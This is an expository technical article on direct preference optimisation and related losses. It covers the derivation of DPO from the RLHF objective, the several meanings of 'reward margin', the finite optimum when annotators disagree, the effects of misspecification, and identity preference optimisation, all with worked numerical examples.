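# Preference-optimisation losses and reward margin maximisation

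## Preference pairs, implicit rewards and the meanings of "margin"

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons between responses. Each training example, called a preference pair, consists of a prompt and two responses to it, one of which an annotator preferred. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced DPO in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), then the dominant way of training on such comparisons. Many variants of DPO have followed.

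These methods are often described as maximising the reward margin, meaning the reward of the preferred response minus the reward of the dispreferred one. Zou, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *HPS*, offer a proof of this for their own loss, and Sasaki and Sato (2026), in *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization*, derive a related result for DPO. The two results concern different margins and different senses of "maximise". Judging whether the description is right requires defining both words, and also "reward", since DPO trains no reward model.

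### From comparisons to rewards

The prompt is $x$, the preferred response is $y_w$ and the dispreferred response is $y_l$. The subscripts stand for "winning" and "losing", though many papers say "chosen" and "rejected". A language model gives every possible response a probability, which is the product of the probabilities of its successive tokens. The model is called a policy when it is treated as a distribution $\pi(y \mid x)$ over responses to a prompt.

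Comparisons come without scores. One of the datasets that Rafailov and colleagues used, Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless set, holds 170,000 dialogues, each ending in two responses and a label for the one that a person preferred. To get from labels to numbers they use the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that each response has a reward $r^*(x,y)$ that nobody observes, and that the probability of preferring one response to another depends only on the difference in rewards:

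$$p^*(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r^*(x,y_1) - r^*(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73% and a difference of 2 gives 88%. The model therefore allows for disagreement, because the response with the lower reward is still preferred some of the time. Adding the same amount to the rewards of all responses to a prompt leaves these probabilities unchanged, so comparisons can determine reward margins but not reward levels.

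RLHF usually starts from a model that developers have already fine-tuned on good demonstrations, and then proceeds in two stages. The developers first fit a reward model $r_\phi$, a network that outputs a score, by minimising $-\log \sigma(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l))$ averaged over the pairs. This is the negative log-likelihood of the labels under Bradley-Terry. They then freeze the reward model and train the policy to maximise

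$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

The reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is normally the fine-tuned model from which this training starts. The KL divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the policy's own responses; it is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference policy. Without this penalty, the policy could drift to responses on which the reward model is no longer accurate, or collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. The reinforcement learning in the second stage is resource-intensive. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, count four models in memory at once, against two for DPO.

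### Deriving the DPO loss

DPO dispenses with the separate reward model by solving the second stage on paper. Take one prompt and any reward function $r$. Flipping the sign of the objective and dividing by $\beta$ turns the task into minimising

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}\right].$$

This would be a KL divergence if the denominator were a probability distribution. It does not sum to one over all responses, so divide it by its sum, $Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, the normaliser or partition function. The result is a proper distribution,

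$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

and the quantity to minimise becomes $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) - \log Z(x)$. The policy has no influence on $Z(x)$. By Gibbs' inequality the KL term is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the optimal policy is $\pi^*$: the reference policy with each response's probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and the total rescaled to one.

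As it stands the formula is hard to use, because $Z(x)$ runs over every possible response. Rafailov and colleagues turn it round. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The last term is the same for both responses to a prompt, and Bradley-Terry needs only the difference of their rewards, so the normaliser cancels. What remains is a preference probability in terms of two policies. Put a trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in the place of the unknown $\pi^*$, take the negative log-likelihood of the labels, and the DPO loss appears:

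$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma(m_\theta)\big], \qquad m_\theta = r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l).$$

Here $r_\theta = \beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ is the implicit reward, so the DPO loss is the reward-model loss with the implicit reward in place of the reward model's score. In DPO, "reward margin" means $m_\theta$, the implicit reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one.

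Rafailov and colleagues prove that the substitution loses nothing, under stated conditions. Two reward functions that differ only by a function of the prompt produce the same preference probabilities and the same optimal policy. Each family of such functions contains exactly one member of the form $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, the one with $Z(x) = 1$ at every prompt. The proof requires $\beta > 0$ and a reference policy that gives every response some probability. The derivation also assumes the Bradley-Terry model and that the policy can be any distribution.

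The equivalence between DPO and RLHF may not hold for a real network, because it cannot represent every distribution. Among the policies the network can represent, the optimum of the KL-penalised objective is the one with the smallest $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$, while the optimum of DPO is the one with the smallest logistic loss on the pairs, which can be a different policy.

### The gradient and its weight

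The derivative of $-\log \sigma(m)$ with respect to $m$ is $-\sigma(-m)$. The reference policy does not change during training, so its logarithms drop out on differentiation, and the gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma(-m_\theta)\,\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big)\Big].$$

The bracket is the direction of steepest increase in the log-probability gap, $\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)$. The reference policy has no part in it and enters only through the weight $\sigma(-m_\theta)$. (An appendix to the 2023 paper prints the weight with the two responses swapped; the formula in its main text is the correct one.)

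In *Lecture 6* of his course on RLHF, Lambert labels the weight "how wrong". If training starts from the reference policy, every margin is initially zero and every weight is 0.5. A pair with a margin of 2 has a weight of 0.12, one at 5 has a weight of 0.007, and one at −2 has a weight of 0.88. The weight shrinks quickly as the margin grows but stays above zero at any finite margin.

Without the weight, the update is plain gradient ascent on the average margin, because the reference terms are constants. Rafailov and colleagues, who introduced DPO, tested something very close to this and rejected it. Their "unlikelihood" baseline raises the log-probability of preferred responses and lowers that of dispreferred ones, with an optional coefficient on the lowering. On prompts from a Reddit summarisation task, the trained model produced the word "when" repeatedly, and they left the baseline out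 of their summarisation and dialogue comparisons because its output was mostly meaningless. The printed evidence is two samples, which illustrate the failure more than they measure it. The failure is easy to explain, though, since a log-probability has no lower bound and, without the weight, a pair whose margin is already huge affects the update as strongly as one that the policy still gets wrong.

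### A worked example

Suppose that for some prompt the reference policy gives the preferred response a probability of 0.2 and the dispreferred one 0.4, and that after training both have a probability of 0.3. Other responses share the remaining 0.4 both before and after training. Let $\beta$ be 0.1, the default used by Rafailov and colleagues.

The implicit reward is 0.1 × ln(0.3/0.2) = 0.0405 for the preferred response and 0.1 × ln(0.3/0.4) = −0.0288 for the dispreferred response. Their difference, the margin, is 0.1 × ln 2 = 0.069. The logistic function turns this into a predicted preference of 51.7%, and the loss is −ln 0.517 = 0.659, down from ln 2 = 0.693 at the start. The weight has fallen from 0.5 to 0.483. Training has doubled the odds of the preferred response relative to the dispreferred one, but has reduced the loss by only about 5%.

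With $\beta = 5$, the largest value that Rafailov and colleagues tried in a sentiment experiment, the same four probabilities give a margin of 3.47 and a loss of 0.031. The policy is the same in both cases. A reward margin is therefore hard to interpret without knowing $\beta$, and comparing margins between runs with different $\beta$ mostly compares the coefficients.

A positive margin does not by itself mean that the policy favours the preferred response. Here the margin is positive because the log-probability gap rose from −0.693 under the reference policy to exactly zero under the trained policy, which makes the two responses equally likely. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) objects on this basis, arguing that DPO matches RLHF only if the optimal RLHF policy itself gives preferred responses the higher probability. That condition is a fair concern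 about what the optimal policy looks like, but the derivation above does not need it, because the normaliser cancels whatever the sign of the gap.

Papers use the word "margin" for several of these quantities. *LSC-DPO* (2026) reserves "preference margin" for the difference before multiplication by $\beta$ (0.693 in the example) and calls the product the "scaled" margin. Zou and colleagues also report margins without $\beta$, so a reported margin of 2.723 from a model trained at $\beta = 0.1$ is 0.272 on the scale of the DPO loss. Sasaki and Sato include $\beta$ but call the result the "log-probability margin". *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) also distinguishes implicit margins, which come from a policy, from explicit ones, which come from a separate reward model.

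### Average, worst-case and hardest-response margins

Everything so far concerns one pair, but a dataset has many, and there is more than one way to reduce their margins to a single quantity to maximise.

The average margin is the mean of $m_\theta$ over all training pairs. The worst-case margin is the smallest $m_\theta$ in the dataset, for a parameter change of fixed size; the size has to be fixed because, wherever margins grow in proportion to the change, doubling the change doubles them all. The hardest-response margin belongs to a single prompt with several dispreferred responses, and equals the reward of the preferred response minus the highest reward among the others:

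$$r_\theta(x, y_w) - \max_j\, r_\theta(x, y_{l,j}).$$

The average margin, the worst-case margin and the hardest-response margin are different targets. If one parameter change gives two pairs margins of 3 and −1, and another of the same size gives both pairs a margin of 0.5, the first produces the higher average margin (1 against 0.5) and the second produces the higher worst-case margin (0.5 against −1). If a prompt's preferred response has a reward of 2, rivals with rewards of 1.9 and −10 give an average margin of 6.05 and a hardest-response margin of 0.1, while two rivals with rewards of 1 make both margins equal to 1. The hardest-response margin can also rise at one prompt without changing the worst-case margin, because the smallest margin in the dataset is at another prompt.

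### What "equivalent to margin maximisation" can mean

For a single pair, the loss $-\log \sigma(m)$ falls whenever the margin $m$ rises, so lowering the loss is the same as raising the margin. With many pairs and one set of parameters, this claim splits into three that can be true or false independently.

The most modest claim is that each training step raises the margin. Rafailov and colleagues describe the DPO update roughly this way, as increasing the relative log-probability of preferred responses. This is correct for a small enough step on one pair, but a step on several pairs can fail to raise even the average margin. Take a model with a single parameter $\theta$ and two conflicting pairs, with margins $3\theta$ and $-\theta$. At $\theta = 1$ the margins are 3 and −1 and the weights are 0.047 and 0.731. The first pair contributes 3 × 0.047 = 0.14 towards raising $\theta$ and the second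 contributes 0.73 towards lowering it, so gradient descent lowers $\theta$. The average margin, which equals $\theta$ here, falls along with the loss.

The limiting direction is where training heads if it never stops. Sasaki and Sato treat the margins as linear in the parameter change and assume separable data, meaning that some setting of the parameters gives every pair a positive margin. The parameters then grow without bound, but the direction of their change converges to the one that maximises the worst-case margin. They take this result from Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*. It does not imply anything about the average margin, or about a run that ends after a few passes through the data.

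Finally, the parameters that minimise the loss might also maximise the margin. Zou and colleagues state their theorem this way, for the hardest-response margin and a limiting form of their loss with infinitely many dispreferred responses. The theorem describes only the optimum, not the path to it. For DPO and the average margin, the claim is false, as the two parameter changes compared earlier show. Margins of 3 and −1 have a higher average than margins of 0.5 and 0.5 (1 against 0.5), but also a higher mean loss (0.681 against 0.474). If those were the only changes available, minimising the loss would mean choosing the smaller average margin. The optima can differ even for a single pair, because when annotators disagree about which response is better, the DPO loss is lowest at a finite margin and rises if the margin grows further.

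## The finite optimum when annotators disagree

Suppose that many annotators compare the same two responses, $y_1$ and $y_2$, and that a proportion $p$ of them prefer $y_1$. Some training examples then list $y_1$ as the preferred response and others list it as the dispreferred one. Let $m$ be the implicit reward of $y_1$ minus that of $y_2$. Each label in favour of $y_1$ contributes a loss of $-\log\sigma(m)$ and each label in favour of $y_2$ contributes $-\log\sigma(-m)$, so the average loss on this pair is

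$$L(m) = -p\log\sigma(m) - (1-p)\log\sigma(-m).$$

Differentiating gives

$$L'(m) = -p\,\sigma(-m) + (1-p)\,\sigma(m) = \sigma(m) - p.$$

The second derivative, $\sigma(m)\sigma(-m)$, is always positive, so the loss has a single minimum, where $\sigma(m) = p$:

$$m^* = \log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

If annotators disagree about a pair, the DPO loss is lowest when the policy's implied preference probability equals the proportion of annotators who hold that preference. This is the population optimum for the pair, meaning the minimiser when the true preference probability is known. The margin at this optimum is finite, and increasing it further raises the loss.

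If $p$ is 0.75, the loss is lowest at a margin of ln 3, or about 1.10, where it is 0.562. It rises to 0.627 at a margin of 2 and to 0.799 at a margin of 3, which is worse than the 0.693 of an untrained policy. Of every four labels, three push the margin up and one pushes it down. At a margin of 1.10, each majority label has a gradient weight of 0.25 and the minority label has a weight of 0.75, so the two sides cancel.

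A small margin can mean a large change in the policy, because the margin includes the factor $\beta$. At $\beta = 0.1$, a margin of ln 3 requires the ratio of the two responses' probabilities to change by a factor of $3^{10}$, about 59,000, from its value under the reference policy. At $\beta = 0.5$, which Rafailov and colleagues used for summarisation, the factor is only 9. Even a factor of 59,000 can come from small changes per token, since a response's probability is a product over many tokens. If the preferred response has 200 tokens and the other response's probability stays fixed, each token has to become about 5.6% more probable on average.

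Disagreement on this scale is common. In a human evaluation that Rafailov and colleagues ran, people agreed 65% of the time when comparing summaries from two good models, and 87% of the time when one model was clearly worse. If people decide independently and every pair has the same $p$, the agreement rate is $p^2 + (1-p)^2$. The two values of $p$ are then roughly 0.77 and 0.93, and the best margins are 1.2 and 2.6.

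Many datasets, however, have only one label per pair. The observed frequency is then 1, and the loss on that pair alone has no finite minimum. Sharing parameters across pairs can keep the optimum finite. *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* (2025) analyses this for log-linear policies, in which the log-probability of a response is a weighted sum of its features, up to a normaliser. The labels then follow a logistic regression whose true parameter is $\beta(\theta^* - \theta_{\mathrm{sft}})$, where $\theta^*$ belongs to the optimal policy and $\theta_{\mathrm{sft}}$ to the fine-tuned starting model. That parameter is finite, and given enough pairs, disagreement between similar ones keeps the estimate near it.

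### Why RLHF has the same optimum

The reward model in RLHF minimises the same logistic loss, so with unlimited data its reward difference on each pair is also $\log(p/(1-p))$. Under Bradley-Terry, this equals the true difference $r^*(x,y_1) - r^*(x,y_2)$. Comparing responses to the same prompt doesn't determine their absolute rewards, so the reward model learns $r^*(x,y) + f(x)$ for some unknown function $f$ of the prompt.

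Rafailov and colleagues call reward functions equivalent if they differ only by a term $f(x)$. Adding $f(x)$ to the reward multiplies both $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r^*(x,y)/\beta}$ and the normaliser $Z(x)$ by $e^{f(x)/\beta}$. This factor cancels in the formula for the optimal policy, so RLHF ends at $\pi^*$ whichever equivalent reward function it has learned.

DPO arrives at the same place. At its population optimum the implicit reward has the right differences too, so

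$$\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} = r^*(x,y) + f(x), \qquad\text{or}\qquad \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r^*(x,y)/\beta}\,e^{f(x)/\beta}.$$

The probabilities on the left sum to one over all responses, which forces $e^{f(x)/\beta}$ to equal $1/Z(x)$. The right-hand side is then exactly $\pi^*$.

Su, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Reveal the Mystery of DPO*, classify training losses by whether the policy has to match the target distribution, the rewards, the reward differences or only the preference probabilities. Each requires less from the data than the one before. DPO matches preference probabilities, and the argument above recovers the reward differences from them, then the rewards up to a constant, then the distribution. Su and colleagues also claim that DPO's target distribution is not $\pi^*$. Under the derivation's assumptions,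 $\pi^*$ is the only optimum, so the claim can be right only where at least one of those assumptions fails.

### What the proof needs

The argument uses two assumptions from the derivation of the DPO loss, Bradley-Terry preferences and a policy class that contains $\pi^*$. It also requires pairs that cover the responses.

DPO and RLHF can have the same optimum even when preferences do not follow the Bradley-Terry model. Suppose that 75% of annotators prefer A to B, 75% prefer B to C and 75% prefer C to A. Each pair taken alone has an optimal margin of ln 3, but the three margins are $r(A) - r(B)$, $r(B) - r(C)$ and $r(C) - r(A)$, which must sum to zero. If the three comparisons are equally common, the loss is lowest when all the margins are zero, so DPO leaves the reference policy unchanged. RLHF does too, because its reward model minimises the same loss and gives A, B and C equal rewards.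 But no true reward $r^*$ exists here, so there is no basis for claiming that the shared policy is optimal.

Coverage is needed because the loss contains only the responses that appear in the data. If annotators compare A with B and never see C, every policy with the right ratio between A and B has the lowest possible loss, whether C has a probability of 9% or 99%. The reward model in RLHF has no information about C either, but the second stage of RLHF has an explicit KL penalty on moving probability there, which the DPO loss lacks. Not every pair has to appear, since the margins between A and B and between B and C determine the margin between A and C. The requirement is stricter with finite data. The error bound for DPO in *A Unified Theoretical Analysis* depends on how well the data cover every policy in the class, which can be much more demanding than covering only the optimal policy.

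### When the policy class is too small

The remaining assumption, that the policy class contains $\pi^*$, is the least likely to hold for real language models, because a network has far fewer parameters than there are possible responses. Statisticians call an estimator misspecified when the truth lies outside the set of models it can fit.

Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, describe what DPO finds instead. The loss on one pair equals the entropy of its labels, which training cannot change, plus the KL divergence from the true preference probability to the predicted one. Adding up over the dataset, DPO minimises

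$$\sum_{x,\,y,\,y'} n_{x,y,y'}\;\mathrm{KL}\big(p^*_{x,y,y'} \,\|\, p^\theta_{x,y,y'}\big),$$

where $n_{x,y,y'}$ counts how often the data compare $y$ with $y'$, and $p^*$ and $p^\theta$ are the true and predicted preference probabilities. If some available policy gets every probability right, all the divergences are zero and the counts do not matter. If none does, DPO has to trade errors on one pair against errors on another, and the counts set the exchange rate.

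The example has no prompt and three responses, A, B and C, with rewards of 2, 3 and 1. Subtracting 1 from each gives an equivalent reward function with values 1, 2 and 0. The reference policy gives each response a probability of one third. The trainable policy has a single parameter $\theta$ and gives A, B and C probabilities proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. It can raise A's probability relative to C's only by lowering B's relative to C's, although A and B both have higher rewards than C.

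If nearly all the data compare A with C, DPO fits that pair. Annotators prefer A to C 73% of the time, which requires a margin of 1, so $\beta\theta = 1$. The implicit reward of B is then −1 relative to C, so the policy implies that 88% of annotators would prefer A to B, when in fact 73% prefer B. Gopalan and colleagues prove for large $\beta$ that the expected reward also falls below that of the reference policy. The implicit reward differences in this family are exactly proportional to $\theta$, so we can also solve the example for other values of $\beta$. The table below gives the results for $\beta = 1$. RLHF here has an accurate reward model, and the final column is the objective it maximises.

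| Training | θ | P(A) | P(B) | P(C) | Mean reward | Mean reward minus KL penalty |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Reference policy | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| DPO, nearly all pairs A–C | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.85 | 0.58 |
| DPO, equal numbers of each pair | −0.43 | 0.21 | 0.48 | 0.31 | 1.17 | 1.11 |
| DPO, nearly all pairs B–C | −2.00 | 0.02 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 1.75 | 1.09 |
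| RLHF, same policy family | −1.00 | 0.09 | 0.66 | 0.25 | 1.42 | 1.15 |
| DPO or RLHF, unrestricted policy | – | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.09 | 1.58 | 1.31 |

The annotators' preferences are the same in every row. If A–B and B–C comparisons are equally common, DPO favours A over B once A–C comparisons outnumber each by about 3.65 to one. More labels in the same proportions would not change this, because the calculation already uses the true probabilities. Better coverage would not change it either, because the reference policy is uniform.

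Gopalan and colleagues propose a remedy, AuxDPO, which adds an adjustable number to the implicit reward of each response during training. A penalty restricts these numbers to reward changes that would not alter the RLHF solution. In the example, such changes add equal amounts to A and B. The true rewards (1, 2, 0) are then the sum of (−0.5, 0.5, 0), which the policy can represent, and (1.5, 1.5, 0), which the added numbers account for. AuxDPO gives $\beta\theta = -0.5$ regardless of the counts. This matches RLHF only when $\beta$ is large enough to keep the policy close to the reference. At $\beta = 10$ the two values of $\theta$ differ by about 5%, but at $\beta = 1$ AuxDPO gives $\theta = -0.5$ and RLHF gives $\theta = -1.00$.

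They also trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, and tested it on the multiple-choice questions of MMLU-Pro. Accuracy was 25.4% before training, 27.1% after DPO and 39.3% after AuxDPO. The gain from AuxDPO is large but is weak evidence about its cause, because the two extra variables AuxDPO gives each training pair might help by absorbing odd labels as well as by correcting misspecification. No one has measured how far a full-sized language model is from representing $\pi^*$.

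Whether RLHF does better than DPO in such cases depends on which model is too small. Shi, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, compare the two with unlimited data and exact optimisation, scoring policies by true mean reward minus the KL penalty. RLHF and DPO perform equally well when the reward model can represent $r^*$ and the policy can represent $\pi^*$. If only the policy class is too small, RLHF does at least as well as DPO and sometimes strictly better, because it learns the correct reward and then optimises for it within the policy class. If only the reward model is too small, DPO has the advantage because it doesn't fit a separate reward model. This case is relevant in practice because Ouyang and colleagues (2022) trained a policy of 175 billion parameters with a reward model of 6 billion.

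When both are too small, neither RLHF nor DPO is always better. They produce the same policy if the reward model can represent exactly the implicit rewards of the policy class and nothing else. In the three-response example, such a reward model would have to give A and B opposite rewards relative to C. It would fit the A–C comparisons at the expense of B, just as DPO does, and the second stage of RLHF would then optimise the policy for the wrong rewards. So RLHF does better in the table because its reward model is more flexible than the policy, and the two-stage procedure alone would not provide this advantage.

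Collecting new comparisons from the current policy changes the counts but does not necessarily remove the problem. Shi and colleagues construct a case in which this online form of DPO does no better than ordinary DPO and worse than RLHF, even with a sampling scheme designed to make its loss approximate the RLHF objective.

### When the log-ratio reward is the right one

The analysis so far takes the implicit reward $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ from the RLHF objective. In *Differential Information*, Won, Lee and colleagues (2025) derive the same formula without that objective. They start from a target policy $\pi^*$ and ask what preference data would lead a learner to it. Their central object, the differential information distribution, is the ratio $\pi^*(y)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$ rescaled to sum to one. It gives the most weight to the responses whose probability must increase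 by the largest factor to turn the reference policy into the target.

In their setting preferred responses are samples from the reference policy, and dispreferred responses are samples from another distribution, $\pi_l$. Disagreement arises because the two overlap, so the same response can turn up on either side. Given two responses $y_1$ and $y_2$, the log-odds that $y_1$ is the preferred one are, by Bayes' rule,

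$$\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_l(y_1)} - \log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2)}{\pi_l(y_2)}.$$

The population optimum of DPO sets the margin equal to these log-odds. The optimum is therefore $\pi^*$ if

$$\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}{\pi_l(y)} \propto \left(\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\right)^{\beta}, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad \pi_l(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\left(\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}{\pi^*(y)}\right)^{\beta}.$$

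Won and colleagues call this a power law. They prove that under it, the log-ratio is the only form of reward, up to an added constant, for which fitting the preferences recovers $\pi^*$. A reward of $\beta\log\pi_\theta$, with no reference policy, would fit the same preferences equally well but produce a policy proportional to $\pi^*/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$.

Suppose there are two responses, each with probability 0.5 under the reference policy, and the target gives them probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25. With $\beta = 1$, the formula gives 0.25 and 0.75 for $\pi_l$. The first response is then preferred in 75% of the pairs that contain both, so the optimal margin is ln 3 and DPO converges to the target.

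Won and colleagues confirmed the result on synthetic data built to satisfy the power law, where DPO came closer to the target than four other preference losses. This checks the algebra but not whether real data follow the power law. They also trained Mistral 7B on two instruction-following datasets with each form of the reward, at four values of $\beta$. A separate reward model scored the responses from the log-ratio form higher. This favours the log-ratio over one alternative but does not show that the power law holds. In the procedure that Rafailov and colleagues describe, both responses come from the same model and an annotator picks between them, so preferred and dispreferred responses are not independent samples from two distributions.

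The power law also has a consequence for log-probability gaps, which Won and colleagues call log-margins. Taking logarithms and subtracting one response from the other gives

$$\text{gap}_{\mathrm{ref}} - \text{gap}_l = \beta\,(\text{gap}_{*} - \text{gap}_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

Wherever the reference policy has a larger gap than $\pi_l$, the target has a larger gap than the reference policy. Won and colleagues state that this ordering is equivalent to the power law, with "sufficiently larger" in place of "larger", and argue that losses designed to widen the gap implicitly assume the power law. The qualification matters because, with a plain "larger", the ordering does not imply the power law once there are three responses. Suppose the gap between the first and second responses grows by 1 from $\pi_l$ to the reference policy and by 2 from there to the target, while the gap between the second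 and third grows by 1 at both steps. The ordering holds for every pair, but the power law requires $\beta = 0.5$ for the first gap and $\beta = 1$ for the second.

Even where the equivalence holds, it does not support making the gap as large as possible. In the two-response case, the gap is −1.10 under $\pi_l$, 0 under the reference policy and 1.10 under the target, so a policy trained to a gap of 3 would overshoot the target.

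## Unlimited margins when every label points one way

For a pair with only one label, the DPO loss $-\log\sigma(m)$ has no minimum at any finite margin. It falls from 0.313 at a margin of 1 to 0.0067 at 5 and 0.000045 at 10, and keeps approaching zero as the margin grows.

The same is true of a whole dataset if the data are separable. Take any policy $\pi$ that gives every pair a positive margin, and define a sharper policy

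$$\pi_t(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{t}.$$

The implicit rewards of $\pi_t$ are $t$ times those of $\pi$, up to a term that depends only on the prompt, so every margin is $t$ times as large. The loss therefore falls towards zero as $t$ grows. If a log-linear policy class contains the reference policy, it also contains every $\pi_t$, so the DPO loss has no minimiser in that class when the data are separable.

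This limits the result that DPO and RLHF have the same optimum. In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) prove a version of that result that does not need the Bradley-Terry model. However, they assume that the reward-model loss has a minimiser, in order to exclude rewards that go to infinity.

Labels can be unanimous even when annotators disagree. If 80% of annotators prefer one response, a single label is always unanimous, and three independent labels all agree 52% of the time.

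### Why the KL penalty stops working

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues show that the KL penalty cannot keep the policy close to the reference policy when preferences are deterministic. If everyone prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$, the Bradley-Terry model requires the reward difference $r(y_1)-r(y_2)$ to be infinite. The optimal policy's odds of $y_2$ against $y_1$ are the reference odds multiplied by $e^{-(r(y_1)-r(y_2))/\beta}$, so they are zero for every finite $\beta$.

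Suppose there are only two responses, the reference policy gives each a probability of 0.5, and $\beta$ is 10, which makes the penalty very strong. The second response keeps a probability of 39% if 99% of annotators prefer the first, and 20% if all but one in a million do. If all of them do, its probability falls to zero. The penalty can't prevent this because the reward difference is then infinite, while the penalty for moving all the probability to one response is only $\beta \ln 2$, or 6.9 here.

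In principle RLHF has the same problem, since its reward model minimises the same logistic loss. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that the problem is less severe in practice because developers regularise the reward model or stop training it early, so its rewards remain finite. The second stage then changes the log-odds by $R/\beta$, where $R$ is the finite reward difference, so $\beta$ controls the policy again. With $R = 3$ in the two-response example, the worse response keeps a probability of 5% at $\beta = 1$ and 43% at $\beta = 10$.

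This explanation is plausible, but the paper does not test it against an RLHF run. Stopping DPO at a margin of 3 would give the same log-odds, $3/\beta$. In RLHF, however, developers can decide when to stop fitting the reward model before they choose $\beta$, whereas in DPO $\beta$ also affects how long the policy takes to reach a given margin.

### Identity preference optimisation

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues propose a loss with a finite optimum even for unanimous labels. They start from a general objective,

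$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\;y'\sim\mu}\big[\Psi\big(p^*(y \succ y')\big)\big] - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

where $\mu$ is the distribution from which the compared responses come, $\Psi$ is any non-decreasing function and $\tau$ plays the role of $\beta$. The prompt is left out to simplify the notation. Choosing $\Psi(q) = \log(q/(1-q))$ under Bradley-Terry gives the RLHF objective, because the expected value of $\Psi$ is then the reward of $y$ plus a constant. This function has no upper limit. Raising a preference probability from 99% to 99.9% earns as much as raising it from 50% to 91%.

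Identity preference optimisation (IPO) uses $\Psi(q) = q$ instead. The reward of a response is now its average win rate against responses from $\mu$, written $w(y) = p^*(y \succ \mu)$, which lies between 0 and 1. The usual formula for the optimal policy gives $\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{w(y)/\tau}$. Let $h_\pi$ be the log-ratio difference, meaning the margin before multiplication by the coefficient:

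$$h_\pi(y,y') = \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} - \log\frac{\pi(y')}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y')}.$$

At the optimum, $h_{\pi^*}(y,y') = (w(y)-w(y'))/\tau$, which cannot exceed $1/\tau$. One could therefore train a policy by minimising the squared difference between the two sides of this equation.

The win rates are unknown, but individual labels can replace them. Let $I$ be 1 if the annotator prefers $y$ and 0 otherwise, and write $u(y)$ for $\log(\pi(y)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y))$, so that $h_\pi = u(y) - u(y')$. Expanding the square, only the product of $h_\pi$ and the target involves both the policy and the preferences. If $y$ and $y'$ are independent draws from $\mu$, the average win rate is one half, and

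$$\mathbb{E}\big[h_\pi\,(w(y)-w(y'))\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[(2w(y)-1)\,u(y)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[h_\pi\, I\big].$$

Replacing $w(y)-w(y')$ with $I$ therefore changes the loss only by a constant. Each labelled pair supplies two terms, one with the preferred response first ($I=1$) and one with it second ($I=0$). Writing $h$ for $h_\pi(y_w,y_l)$, their average is

$$\tfrac12\Big[\big(h-\tfrac1\tau\big)^2 + h^2\Big] = \Big(h-\frac{1}{2\tau}\Big)^2 + \frac{1}{4\tau^2}.$$

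The IPO loss is thus a squared error with a target of $1/(2\tau)$ for the log-ratio difference. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) puts the coefficient inside the square, so the target becomes 1/2 on the scale of the DPO margin, whatever the value of $\tau$.

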